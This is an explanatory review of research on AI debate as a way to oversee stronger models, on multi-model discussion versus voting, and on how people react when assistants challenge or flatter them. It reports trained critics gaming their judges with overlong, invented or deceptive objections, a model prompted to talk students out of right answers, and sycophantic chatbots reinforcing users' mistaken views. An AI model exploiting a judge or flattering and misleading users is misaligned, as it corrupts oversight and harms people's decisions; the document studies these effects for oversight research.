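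A further experiment tested debate with an even weaker judge, which couldn't reason privately and had to answer in fewer than 50 words. The judge did worst alone, better with a critic and best when the solver could also reply to the critique. With that reply, the solver nearly matched the accuracy it had reached in ordinary debates with the normal judge. The reply made no difference with the normal judge, which was already doing well without it.

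The researchers also tried two ways of helping the judge without a critic, and neither worked. The solver learned to exploit the judge faster when the judge compared two solutions side by side, and it became less accurate when it had to write its solution in short numbered steps.

It is less clear whether the critic has to train along with the solver. Kenton and colleagues conclude that training the critic is essential, because in their preliminary runs, critics that didn't train gave results similar to or worse than the judge alone. But they also cite an experiment by Gould and colleagues that imitated training by choosing the best of several outputs. In that experiment, optimising the critic as well as the solver added little.

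### How critics exploit the judge

In the DeepMind team's first experiments, the critic had no length limit. Its critiques grew much longer, the judge tended to favour long arguments, and the critic soon won almost every debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, report that accuracy collapsed as a result. This makes sense, because if the judge votes against every solution, right and wrong ones both get a reward of about zero and the solver has nothing to learn from.

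The rules also favour the critic, because it can read the solution before choosing an objection, while the solution has to withstand any objection the critic raises.

A critic in this game also has no reason to be selective. If it confirms that a right answer is right, the solver will probably get all the votes and the critic will earn nothing. If it makes a false objection, it earns something whenever the judge believes it. False alarms count against a challenge in the net-value formula, but they don't reduce the critic's reward. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did so by the end. It learned to nitpick whether the researchers told it to be an "Honest Broker" who confirms correct solutions or to make the strongest case it could against every solution.

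The researchers prevented the collapse by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalizing the critic for going over. The critic could still reason privately at any length. All three limits worked and led to similar peak accuracy. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive, used more bold text and occasionally dominated the debate, but the solver's accuracy did not fall.

A length limit also restricts good critiques. The critic might need more than 150 words to explain a subtle mistake in a long solution, and without that explanation the judge may accept a wrong answer. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this drawback, but they think that, with current models and rules, critics will learn to exploit the judge unless something restricts them.

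A word limit does not make the critic honest either. With the weakened judge, it often invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. In the main experiment, it pointed out real gaps in the reasoning, but it also wrote in capital letters and insisted that solutions contained catastrophic flaws.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton are willing to accept a critic that lies because they discard its critiques after training and keep only the solver's first answer. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues a case as hard as possible, whatever the truth. Accepting a lying critic is reasonable if the aim is a better solver, but it means developers shouldn't give users this critic to check their work.

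A separate experiment suggests that the judge is part of the problem. A critic learned reasonably well when the researchers rewarded it for correctly saying whether a solution was right, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for persuading the judge to reach the correct verdict. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or the critic's arguments may have changed them too rarely.

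*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) recommends rewarding critics for objections that the judge can check, such as a specific input that makes a program fail, and letting critics agree with the solution. These recommendations are based on debates run without training. Letting critics agree may not be enough by itself, since Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs that allowed draws did no better than the judge alone.

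### A similar experiment in which the judge got worse

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time. Their solver also became more accurate, but their critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, and the judge became less reliable. Kenton and colleagues describe several differences between the two experiments:

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
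|---|---|---|
| Model in training | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, less capable |
| Maths problems | Hard enough to leave room for improvement | MATH, which the starting model could already mostly solve |
| Solver's and critic's reasoning | Long private reasoning | Restricted to 768 tokens |
| Judge during debate training | Stable for much longer | Increasingly misled |

Kenton and colleagues think Wells and colleagues restricted the model's reasoning because the problems were too easy for it. The restriction left the model room to improve, but some of the improvement may have come from learning to work within the restriction. At DeepMind, the model had to learn to solve harder problems and to criticise the solutions.

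Neither team varied these features one at a time, so it isn't clear which of them matters. DeepMind's word limits may explain at least as much, since its critic also exploited the judge without these features. Wells and colleagues' critics, by contrast, could write several hundred words.

In their experiment, the critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotional language, and the judge rejected more and more correct answers. In a longer version of the debate, the critic learned to approve the solution at first and then condemn it in its final turn, after the solver's last chance to reply. The results are preliminary, with one run for each version.

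The solver may have improved while the judge got worse because training compares several attempts at the same problem, so the judge only has to favor right answers somewhat over wrong ones. If it accepts 20% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, it rejects most right answers, but a right answer still gets four times as much reward on average as a wrong one. Kenton and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they told the critic to mislead their weakened judge. The judge did worse, but the solver's accuracy rose about as much as it did with an ordinary critic.

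## When an opposing argument makes a judge more accurate

Debate can also help a judge decide a single question when the models have not been trained to argue. Experiments with such models can measure the effect of adding an opponent, because the debaters and the judge stay the same throughout.

Whether debate makes a judge more accurate depends on what it is compared with. Researchers usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single consultant argues for one answer. In most experiments, the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who believes every consultant scores 50%. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, acknowledge that this makes consultancy easy to beat. A judge who answers alone is a harder baseline to beat and a more informative one.

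### When the judge can't see the source

The first successes came from reading tests in which the debaters had read a story and the judge hadn't. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), human judges were right 84% of the time after a debate between two people, compared with 74% after hearing one human consultant. With AI models in those roles, the figures were 78% for debate and 80% for consultancy, so the opponent made no clear difference. The AI debaters quoted less than half as much evidence as the human ones, and 35% of what they quoted was repeated from earlier quotations. The AI consultants were also poor at defending wrong answers, so judges needed an opponent less.

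A 2024 study by Khan and colleagues found that stronger AI debaters did help on the same kind of test. Kenton and colleagues extended the comparison to nine tasks, with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro arguing before four judge models that ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. When only the debaters could see an article, debate beat consultancy. It also beat having the judge answer without the article, except when the judge was Gemma. But all the judges did best when they read the article themselves. Much of the benefit in these tests therefore seems to come from giving the judge evidence it lacks.

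### When the judge can see everything

On maths, logic and general-knowledge questions with no hidden text, debate lost most of its advantage over the judge answering alone. GPT-3.5 was somewhat more accurate with a debate than alone (p = 0.037, where p is the chance of a difference at least this large if debate has no effect). Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference, and Gemma and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse with a debate than alone.

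Kenton and colleagues also let the expert, Gemini, choose which answer to defend, which is closer to how people use an assistant. Gemini chose correctly on 84% of the questions without hidden text. Judges who heard only Gemini mostly agreed with it, whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent argued for the other answer, the judges caught many more of Gemini's mistakes but also rejected more of its right answers. Overall accuracy stayed about the same for the strongest judge and fell for the weaker ones.

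The opponent has to object every time, even though the expert is usually right, so most of its objections are unwarranted. These objections can lead the judge to reject more right answers than wrong ones, as can also happen when a model revises its answers after a critique.

### A critic that knows more than the judge

In May 2026, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal studied when a critic helps a judge who can see everything. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a proposer writes a solution and the judge decides whether it is right. In consultancy, the proposer then defends the solution alone. In debate, a critic first states whether it agrees, and both then give two speeches. Neither the proposer nor the critic has to defend a view it rejects, so consultancy is a stronger baseline here than in most earlier work.

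The tasks were 976 programming-competition problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer a rule from examples and apply it to produce an exact grid. The researchers scored judges with macro-F1, here the average of two F1 scores, one for identifying right solutions and one for identifying wrong ones. If 74% of solutions are right, calling every solution right would give a judge 74% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 43 out of 100.

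The table shows how much debate improved on consultancy. The last two columns give the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had worked through the problem itself, based on a sample of transcripts for the programming tasks.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 | Judge checked: consultancy | Judge checked: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
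| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | ARC-AGI-2 | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | ARC-AGI-2 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate clearly helped in the first three pairings. A simpler prompt for the judge reduced the gain in the first pairing to 7.3 points, so Elasky and colleagues report a range of 7 to 16 points. Judges in these three pairings accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 points less often, without rejecting many more right ones. The researchers found no effect in the other two pairings, though they could have missed a gain of less than about three to five points.

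They propose two conditions for debate to help. One is that the critic must tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge does when it sees only the solution. In the last two pairings, the critic had almost no advantage. The debaters in all five pairings were better at checking solutions than at writing them, so that alone isn't enough.

The judge must also check what the critic claims. If a critic says that a program fails on an empty list, the judge can trace what the program does with an empty list, or it can repeat that the critic found a bug. gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in far fewer of its correct verdicts when a critic was present than when there was none.

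Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show whether either matters by itself. The successful pairings also used the most capable models. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings are enough to support a hypothesis but not to establish a general law.

In the successful pairings, the judge's score ended up within three points of the critic's, so adopting the critic's verdict would have worked about as well. A judge is most useful when the critic may be dishonest, but these critics were free to agree and weren't trained to win. The results therefore don't show how well these judges would resist a critic that had learned to exploit them, as in the debate training described earlier.

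### How much depends on the judge

The researchers reran the verdicts for the first Qwen pairing with a stronger judge and with the simpler prompt. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and work through an example before deciding.

| Judge and prompt | Consultancy | Debate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, original | 69.2 | 83.3 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler | 77.4 | 84.7 | 7.3 |
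| Qwen3.5-122B, original | 80.5 | 83.7 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler | 82.0 | 83.9 | 1.9 |

The gains are calculated from unrounded scores, and the last gain isn't statistically significant. Consultancy scores rose as the judge or its prompt improved, while debate scores hardly changed, so a critic and a better judge were largely substitutes on these problems. The simpler prompt isn't always better. It lowered gpt-oss-20B's scores, partly because that judge more often gave its verdict in an unreadable format.

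Rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening position agreed with judges who saw the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues also found no significant effect from cutting debates from three turns to one. For a single decision, one independent critique seems to be enough, and it uses less compute than a full debate.

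A second consultant was not a good substitute for the critic. Adding one raised macro-F1 by 2.1 points in the stronger Qwen pairing, which could be chance, and lowered it by 5.6 points in the weaker one. In Arnesen and colleagues' reading test, two consultants helped the judge almost as much as a debate did, but those consultants argued for opposite answers. Here, each consultant defended its own solution, so the judge got more arguments but not necessarily a reason to doubt them.

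Flawed tests can also make a good debate look harmful. In earlier experiments on the BigCodeBench benchmark, judges appeared to accept 90% of wrong programs after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the program. Elasky and colleagues traced this to faulty instructions and tests. One task asked for a series of dates that included both the first and last day, but its test required one date fewer. Both debaters followed the instructions, the judge accepted the program, and the test marked it wrong. Using an automated review, they found possible faults in 646 of the 1,140 tasks.

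### Human judges with mistaken beliefs

People often come to a debate with an opinion. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied this using 100 pairs of true and false statements about science and technology. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which limited an existing market, and the false one is that the government funded early research and then decided such flights weren't viable.

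About half of the participants began with a false general belief, for example that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They chose a statement, read an argument and chose again. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 took three turns each, of up to 100 words.

| What people read | People | Right before | Right after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
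| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | – | – |

The improvement after debate is statistically significant (p = 0.028), but the change after consultancy isn't (p = 1.0). The study's 507 human judgements cover five experiments, and the main debate result comes from only 92 people. Participants who began with the false general belief improved from 20% to 44%, so most still chose the false statement.

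Consultancy made people more confident without making them more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, a larger increase than after debate (58 to 68).

These results are better evidence that people improved after a debate than that debate works better than consultancy. The debate group started ten points lower than the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. The groups' final accuracy differed by nine points, with a margin of error of about 15, according to a rough calculation from the published counts.

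*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), an earlier experiment, provides stronger evidence that debate makes judges more accurate than consultancy does. People judged claims about COVID-19, and their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. The ten-point difference in final accuracy was statistically significant. Consultancy reduced accuracy most among people who began with mainstream beliefs, from 63.4% to 55.9%.

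Carro and colleagues also suggest that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions, but their experiment doesn't establish this. People read a debate on one statement and then answered a question about another statement on the same topic. Their final accuracy wasn't significantly better than guessing (p = 1.0 after correction for multiple tests). The researchers point out that it was close to the accuracy of people who answered the debated question, but the uncertainty range for that difference runs from 13 points lower to 15 points higher.

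### Model judges of the same debates

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to language models. These are the results for six of the models when the researchers hadn't assigned them any beliefs:

| Judge | Right before | Right after debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
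| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

GPT-5.2 clearly improved and Gemma clearly got worse. Claude Sonnet 4's decline misses the usual 0.05 threshold, so it may be chance. Sonnet also did worse after consultancy, falling from 84.4% to 76.6% (p = 0.041), so the opponent probably wasn't the main cause of its decline.

The contrast in the paper's title is therefore too simple. Every model in the table except Gemma was much more accurate after the debate than the human judges. These models could already answer most of the questions correctly before the debate, so they had little room to improve, whereas the people were reading about unfamiliar subjects. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, which fits both the reading tests and Elasky and colleagues' first condition.

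A larger ability gap between debater and judge doesn't always help, though. Gemma 3 4B is far weaker than the debaters and lost the most accuracy. Kenton and colleagues' weakest judge also did worse with debate than alone on questions without hidden text. A judge may need to be able to follow and check an argument before it can learn from it.

The researchers also gave models a true or false general belief in their instructions, to make them more like the human judges. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1%. Sonnet moved further towards whichever belief it was given. Its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with the true belief and fell from 13% to 8% with the false one, although neither change was significant. These models may partly have been following their instructions, which told them to answer from the assigned viewpoint but also to revise it if the debate gave them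 good reasons.

### Discussion followed by a vote

Many papers also use "debate" for a method that has no separate judge. Several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own, and the most common final answer becomes the group's answer. Either the discussion or the vote could raise accuracy. In the experiments on revision described earlier, Huang and colleagues found that voting alone was more accurate than discussion when both used the same number of replies.

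Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the two on seven tests. They used five copies of a small model and compared a vote on the first answers with a vote after discussion:

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Five copies, vote only | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Five copies, two rounds of discussion, then vote | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five copies, five rounds of discussion, then vote | 70.5% | 67.6% |

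Voting without discussion scored highest for both models. After five rounds of discussion, Qwen scored lower than a single copy answering alone, although Choi and colleagues describe discussion as consistently better than one model. Qwen's averages depend heavily on one arithmetic test, where voting scored 99% and two rounds of discussion scored 76%. Without that test, both methods average about 73%, so the safer conclusion for Qwen is that discussion added nothing to voting. For Llama, voting still averages about two points higher.

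Choi and colleagues explain this with a simple model of belief, in which each model keeps a count for every possible answer and adds one whenever another model gives that answer. Suppose a model has a count of 6 for the right answer and 4 for the wrong one, so it gives the right answer 60% of the time. It then reads a reply from an identical model. That reply is right 60% of the time, which raises the model's belief to 7/11, and wrong 40% of the time, which lowers it to 6/11. The average is

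$$0.6 \times \frac{7}{11} + 0.4 \times \frac{6}{11} = 0.6,$$

exactly where it started. A quantity whose expected next value equals its current value is called a martingale. Voting, by contrast, benefits from independent answers. If five models are each right 60% of the time and there are only two options, the majority is right about 68% of the time.

In this theory, every answer adds one count, whatever reasons come with it. A model that can recognise a good argument doesn't have to treat answers this way, and accuracy can then rise. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts this account with a theory by Hu and colleagues, who prove that discussion can beat a majority vote under certain conditions. Elasky and colleagues' conditions suggest that identical models gain so little because no participant is better than the others at spotting mistakes.

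Discussion would help a great deal if models never abandoned right answers. When Choi and colleagues used the answer key to prevent this, Qwen's average accuracy after five rounds rose to 82.9%. Real users have no answer key, so the researchers also tried pulling each model towards the majority answer. That raised Qwen's average after discussion to about 76%, still no better than a plain vote.

Other recent results are mostly similar. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that discussion always lowered accuracy on a test of everyday knowledge, even in groups with more strong models than weak ones. In *Voting or Consensus?* (2025), accuracy fell slightly as three models went from one round of discussion to ten. *HCP-MAD* (2026) is a partial exception. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, combining votes from models that had reviewed the discussion with votes from independent models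 scored 54.0%, compared with 52.5% for independent models alone. The percentages are consistent with a test of 198 questions, on which the difference would be three questions.

Carro and colleagues found a similar pattern among judges who had already read a debate. They put human judges of the same debate into groups of three and took each group's majority vote, without any discussion. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. In a separate experiment, people discussed the debate in small groups before giving a final answer. Their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%, but their confidence rose from 66 to 71.

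Whether discussion made model judges more accurate depended on the make-up of the panel. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%, largely because panels with a correct majority gave up right answers. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels with different models and personas from 58.3% to 64.3%. The researchers varied the models and personas together, so it isn't clear which made discussion useful.

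## How people decide when an assistant challenges them

People who use an assistant usually have a question and an opinion of their own, and they hear only one adviser, whereas a debate judge hears two prepared cases and picks one. Suppose a user plans to put all their savings into one company's shares, and the assistant objects. The user might make a better decision, or make the same decision with less confidence. They might also feel that they have thought harder, or dislike the assistant for objecting. Studies often treat one of these outcomes as evidence of another, but the outcomes can move in opposite directions.

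All the experiments in this section involved real people, but none of the researchers trained a model to challenge the participants. They prompted an existing model, added questions to an interface or scripted the assistant's advice. The results therefore show how people react to challenges, but we can learn little from them about how well a trained model would choose when to challenge someone.

### Showing people evidence against their guess

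In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) used a puzzle from psychology in which players see the numbers 2-4-6 and guess the hidden rule behind them. The real rule is that all three numbers are even, but a natural first guess is narrower, such as even numbers that rise by two. Players state a guess, rate how likely it is to be right and receive another sequence that fits the rule. They make three guesses.

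The researchers recruited 557 people and prompted GPT-5.1 to supply the sequences in one of five ways:

| What the assistant showed | Found the rule | Change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Random even-number sequences from a fixed list | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Sequences that contradicted the player's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Sequences of the model's choice, with enthusiastic praise | 11.8% | – |
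| Sequences that fitted the player's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Sequences of the model's choice, with no special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The paper's main comparison is between the first and last rows, where random evidence led to five times as many discoveries as the ordinary chatbot. But the assistant that gave random evidence ignored the player's guess rather than challenging it. The assistant designed to contradict the guess did only about half as well as the random one. It beat the ordinary chatbot by 8.2 points, which is significant on the planned one-sided test (p = 0.043), although the 95% confidence interval just includes zero. Its lead over the assistant that confirmed guesses could easily be chance (p = 0.143).

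Random sequences may have worked better because they rule out more wrong guesses. If a player guesses "increases by two", the sequence 2-8-14 disproves it but still fits "rising even numbers" and "equal steps". A random sequence such as 14-2-8 would disprove all three. Batista and Griffiths didn't test this explanation. If it is right, an assistant that objects only to what the user has just said can leave the user with a slightly different mistake.

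They also show mathematically why confirming examples make people surer without making them more accurate. Suppose 60 of 100 players guess "even numbers rising by two" and 40 guess the true rule. If the assistant gives each player an example of their own guess, the 60 become surer of the wrong rule and the 40 become surer of the right one, but the split stays at 60 to 40. In general, if people choose each guess as often as they believe it, then

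$$\mathbb{E}\big[p(h \mid d_0, d_1)\big] = p(h \mid d_0),$$

where $h$ is a possible rule, $d_0$ is the first sequence and $d_1$ is an example the assistant draws from the player's guess. The average belief in each rule doesn't change. This is the martingale property from the theory of model discussions, and it doesn't require the player to be biased. The player only has to believe that the assistant chose its example independently.

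A fall in confidence was usually appropriate, because even in the group that was right most often, about 70% of players still had the wrong rule. That group also lost the most confidence, so confidence after a challenge is a poor measure of whether the challenge helped. In the same group, 16.1% of people never gave a final rating, compared with 1.8% of those who saw confirming sequences. Some may have quit out of frustration, though the study doesn't show why they stopped.

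The experiment also had no group that worked without an assistant, so it can't show that the ordinary chatbot made people worse at the puzzle than they would have been alone.

### Talking people out of a right answer

A mistaken challenge can do direct harm. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* They had students answer 30 difficult two-option questions, mostly on physics and probability, and then discuss five of them with GPT-4.5 as an adviser. The researchers prompted the model to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as possible and allowed it to say false things.

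Their third experiment, with 420 students, ended with the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The assistant always argued for the wrong answer, and 42% of the students who had a conversation with it switched to that answer. Other students saw only a one-line message naming the wrong answer as correct, and 17% of them switched. The researchers estimated that about 3% would have switched by chance.

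These figures give a rough value for $l$, the net-value formula's term for the accuracy lost to an unwarranted challenge. For confident users who were right, $l$ was about 0.4 after a conversation and somewhat under 0.2 after a bare statement.

The harm also depended on what had happened in the first four discussions. The assistant had been either right every time or wrong every time, and only some of the students learned the correct answers as they went along. The table shows how many then gave up their right answer:

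| First four discussions | Conversation, answers revealed | Conversation, answers hidden | One-line message, answers revealed | One-line message, answers hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant always right | 67% | 38% | 25% | 19% |
| Assistant always wrong | 21% | 48% | 6% | 16% |

Students who learned the answers became much more wary of the assistant that had misled them. Those who didn't showed no such caution, and the difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. Most people who consult an assistant are probably closer to the second group, since they don't know the answer.

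The 67% figure suggests that people come to trust an assistant that is usually right, so its rare mistakes do more damage. Training a model to make fewer unwarranted challenges lowers the false-alarm rate $f$, but it may also raise $l$ for the false alarms that remain.

Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment compared right and wrong challenges directly. Adults in the United States discussed questions with either GPT-5 or another participant, and learned the correct answer each time. On the last question the adviser always disagreed with them, and it was right about half the time:

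| Adviser | People who accepted a right challenge | People who accepted a wrong challenge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78% | 63% |
| Another person | 65% | 33% |

Let $w$ be the share of an adviser's challenges that are right. The change in accuracy per challenge from GPT-5 is then

$$0.78\,w - 0.63\,(1-w),$$

which is positive only when $w$ is above about 45%. For the human advisers, the break-even is about 34%. When half of the challenges are right, these rates imply a gain of 7.5 points from GPT-5 and 16 points from a person. GPT-5 was the more persuasive adviser but the less helpful one, because people accepted its wrong challenges almost as readily as its right ones. This contrast between the advisers is tentative, as the difference in how well people told right challenges from wrong ones wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.27).

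Confidence was again a poor guide to accuracy. The last question in the first experiment was one the student had been unsure about. Students' average confidence on it rose from 21% before the conversation to 76% afterwards, while their accuracy went from 51% to 47%. In the debate experiments, people who heard one consultant argue for an answer also became more confident without becoming more accurate.

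These experiments probably overstate the harm an ordinary assistant would do, since few assistants are told to win an argument by any means. But a model may defend its own mistakes just as fluently. Across the experiments, flattery was the tactic most strongly linked to successful persuasion, so a pleasant tone doesn't make a mistaken challenge safer.

### Arguing against the assistant's own advice

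An assistant can also challenge its own recommendation by giving reasons why it might be wrong. Srinivasan and Thomason call these reasons counter-explanations in *Adjust for Trust* (2026). Their assistant shows them only when a user's trust is high, and gives reasons supporting its advice when trust is low.

Most of their experiments used a scripted assistant with a set rate of mistakes. Each person worked through 30 problems, either school science questions or medical cases, and the medical group consisted of doctors. For each problem:

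1. The user chose an answer alone.
2. The assistant recommended an answer and stated its confidence, and the user made a final choice.
3. The user learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the assistant.

Trust strongly affected whether doctors accepted the assistant's diagnoses. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. A warning that the assistant may be wrong would therefore help users who trust it too much and harm those who trust it too little.

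Matching the explanation to the user's trust made people less likely both to accept wrong advice and to reject right advice. Across the tests, this inappropriate reliance fell by up to 38%, and accuracy rose by up to 20%. These are the best results, and each condition had only 20 or 30 people, so the typical benefit is probably smaller. Srinivasan and Thomason also found that the approach worked when the assistant was a real language model.

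A simpler remedy, making people wait before they could answer, reduced acceptance of wrong advice but didn't help people accept good advice. Some of the benefit of a challenge may therefore come from slowing the user down, regardless of its content.

The method has practical drawbacks. People had to report their trust after every problem, which itself adds friction, and they learned the right answer each time. The researchers tried to infer trust from people's behavior during the task, but the estimates weren't accurate enough to tell when trust was very high or very low.

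### Questions that make people stop and think

Cognitive forcing functions are design features that make users think before they can continue, much like a checklist that a surgeon must complete before an operation. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested them with 214 people who used AI for writing tasks. The system produced a plan and a draft, and some people had to answer short questions about the plan before they could review the draft.

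One version had questions about what the plan assumed. A plan for summarising product reviews, for example, might assume that every review is genuine. Another version had questions about what would happen if a step in the plan changed, and a third had both kinds. A control group answered no questions.

Questions about assumptions did the most to reduce overreliance (accepting AI output that wasn't good enough), and they didn't add to people's mental effort. Asking "what if" questions as well seemed to bring no extra benefit and may have made things worse. Yet people thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, so a developer who chose between the two kinds by asking users would have picked the less effective one.

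*"It makes you think"* (Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) also relies mainly on participants' own sense that they benefited. In this Microsoft study, 24 people used an AI tool to make shortlists. The tool suggested criteria, and for some participants it showed a "provocation" beside each one, a critique of up to two sentences written by a language model. For example, if the tool suggested ranking houses by price, a provocation might warn that the cheapest ones could need expensive repairs.

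Participants described thinking more critically about the suggestions, and Drosos and colleagues conclude that provocations can encourage this. But a shortlist has no correct answer, so the study can't show that anyone chose better. With 24 people split between the two versions, it could detect only very large differences in questionnaire scores. The researchers present their work mainly as a study of people's experience and discuss how hard it is to measure the effect of provocations.

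In their interviews, how people responded to a provocation depended on how urgent and important the task was, how much they already knew, whether they could act on the criticism and how responsible they felt for the result. The cost $c$ in the net-value formula therefore depends on the situation, as it does for clarifying questions.

Groups can react differently from individuals, because a challenge from a machine may save someone from having to disagree with colleagues. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 48 people in 12 groups, each with three "senior" members and one "junior" member. The junior's situation gave them a reason to disagree with the others, and the seniors believed they would decide whether the junior received a bonus.

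Each group made one decision alone and another with GPT-4o as a devil's advocate, which posted a counter-argument after about every eight messages. The members then rated the discussion on seven-point scales:

| Average rating | Without the devil's advocate | With it | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the process | 5.10 | 5.55 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with the decision | 5.31 | 5.89 | Yes |
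| Feeling safe to speak up | 5.38 | 5.65 | No |
| Mental workload | 3.93 | 4.12 | No |

The junior members' satisfaction with the decision rose most, from 4.08 to 4.96. But the groups were deciding whom to promote and which firm to hire, and the researchers designed the options as trade-offs without a right answer. A group can be happier with a bad decision, so these ratings aren't evidence that the decisions improved.

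The small increase in workload could be due to chance, but a study of this size could also fail to detect a real increase. The devil's advocate produced counterarguments on a schedule, whether or not the group had overlooked anything. Lee and colleagues recommend paying attention to how often such an assistant intervenes and whether it interrupts the conversation.

Earlier research also suggests a trade-off between benefit and comfort. Ghosh and colleagues describe experiments by Buçinca and colleagues in which the interventions that reduced overreliance most were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. The questions about assumptions seem to avoid the extra effort, but people still seem to misjudge what works.

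### Whether people prefer an assistant that agrees

The best-known evidence that people prefer agreement comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which reports three experiments, with 2,405 participants, on personal conflicts. In the first two, participants imagined being the person Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, and read one AI-written reply. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns.

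Half of the replies endorsed what the person had done and the other half disapproved. For the comparison, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, the researchers instructed a model to be critical of the user but still polite. The table shows the estimated effect of receiving the agreeable version, on seven-point scales:

| Rating | First imagined dispute study | Second imagined dispute study | Own past conflict |
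|---|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People also trusted the agreeable assistant more. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement.

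Replies in a warm, human style and replies in a neutral one had similar effects on people's judgements. People rated advice lower when they believed it came from an AI rather than a person, but it influenced them just as much. Telling users that they are talking to a machine, or making the machine less chatty, therefore seems unlikely to solve the problem.

The imagined disputes are clearer evidence of harm than the chats about real conflicts, because people became more sure they were right in disputes where Reddit users had judged them wrong. Other people may not share those users' standards. There was no comparable outside judgement of the real conflicts. Some of those participants may have been right, in which case agreeing with them would have been accurate.

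The experiments also compare agreement only with disapproval. Cheng and colleagues considered a neutral reply but found that people often read it as approval. The results therefore can't show how much of the difference comes from agreement raising people's confidence and how much from criticism lowering it, or whether people would have judged better without any AI.

### When agreeable advice still helps

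*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included a group without AI and reached a more reassuring result. The 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, including financial choices, forecasts, probability problems and decisions about sharing money with a stranger. After reading each problem, participants said which way they were leaning. They then decided either alone or after chatting with an ordinary AI assistant or the same assistant prompted to be more sycophantic.

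The ordinary assistant was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning, and it was more flattering than critical in all 30 tasks. Conlon and Schwardmann checked 54 other models and found that this level of sycophancy was typical.

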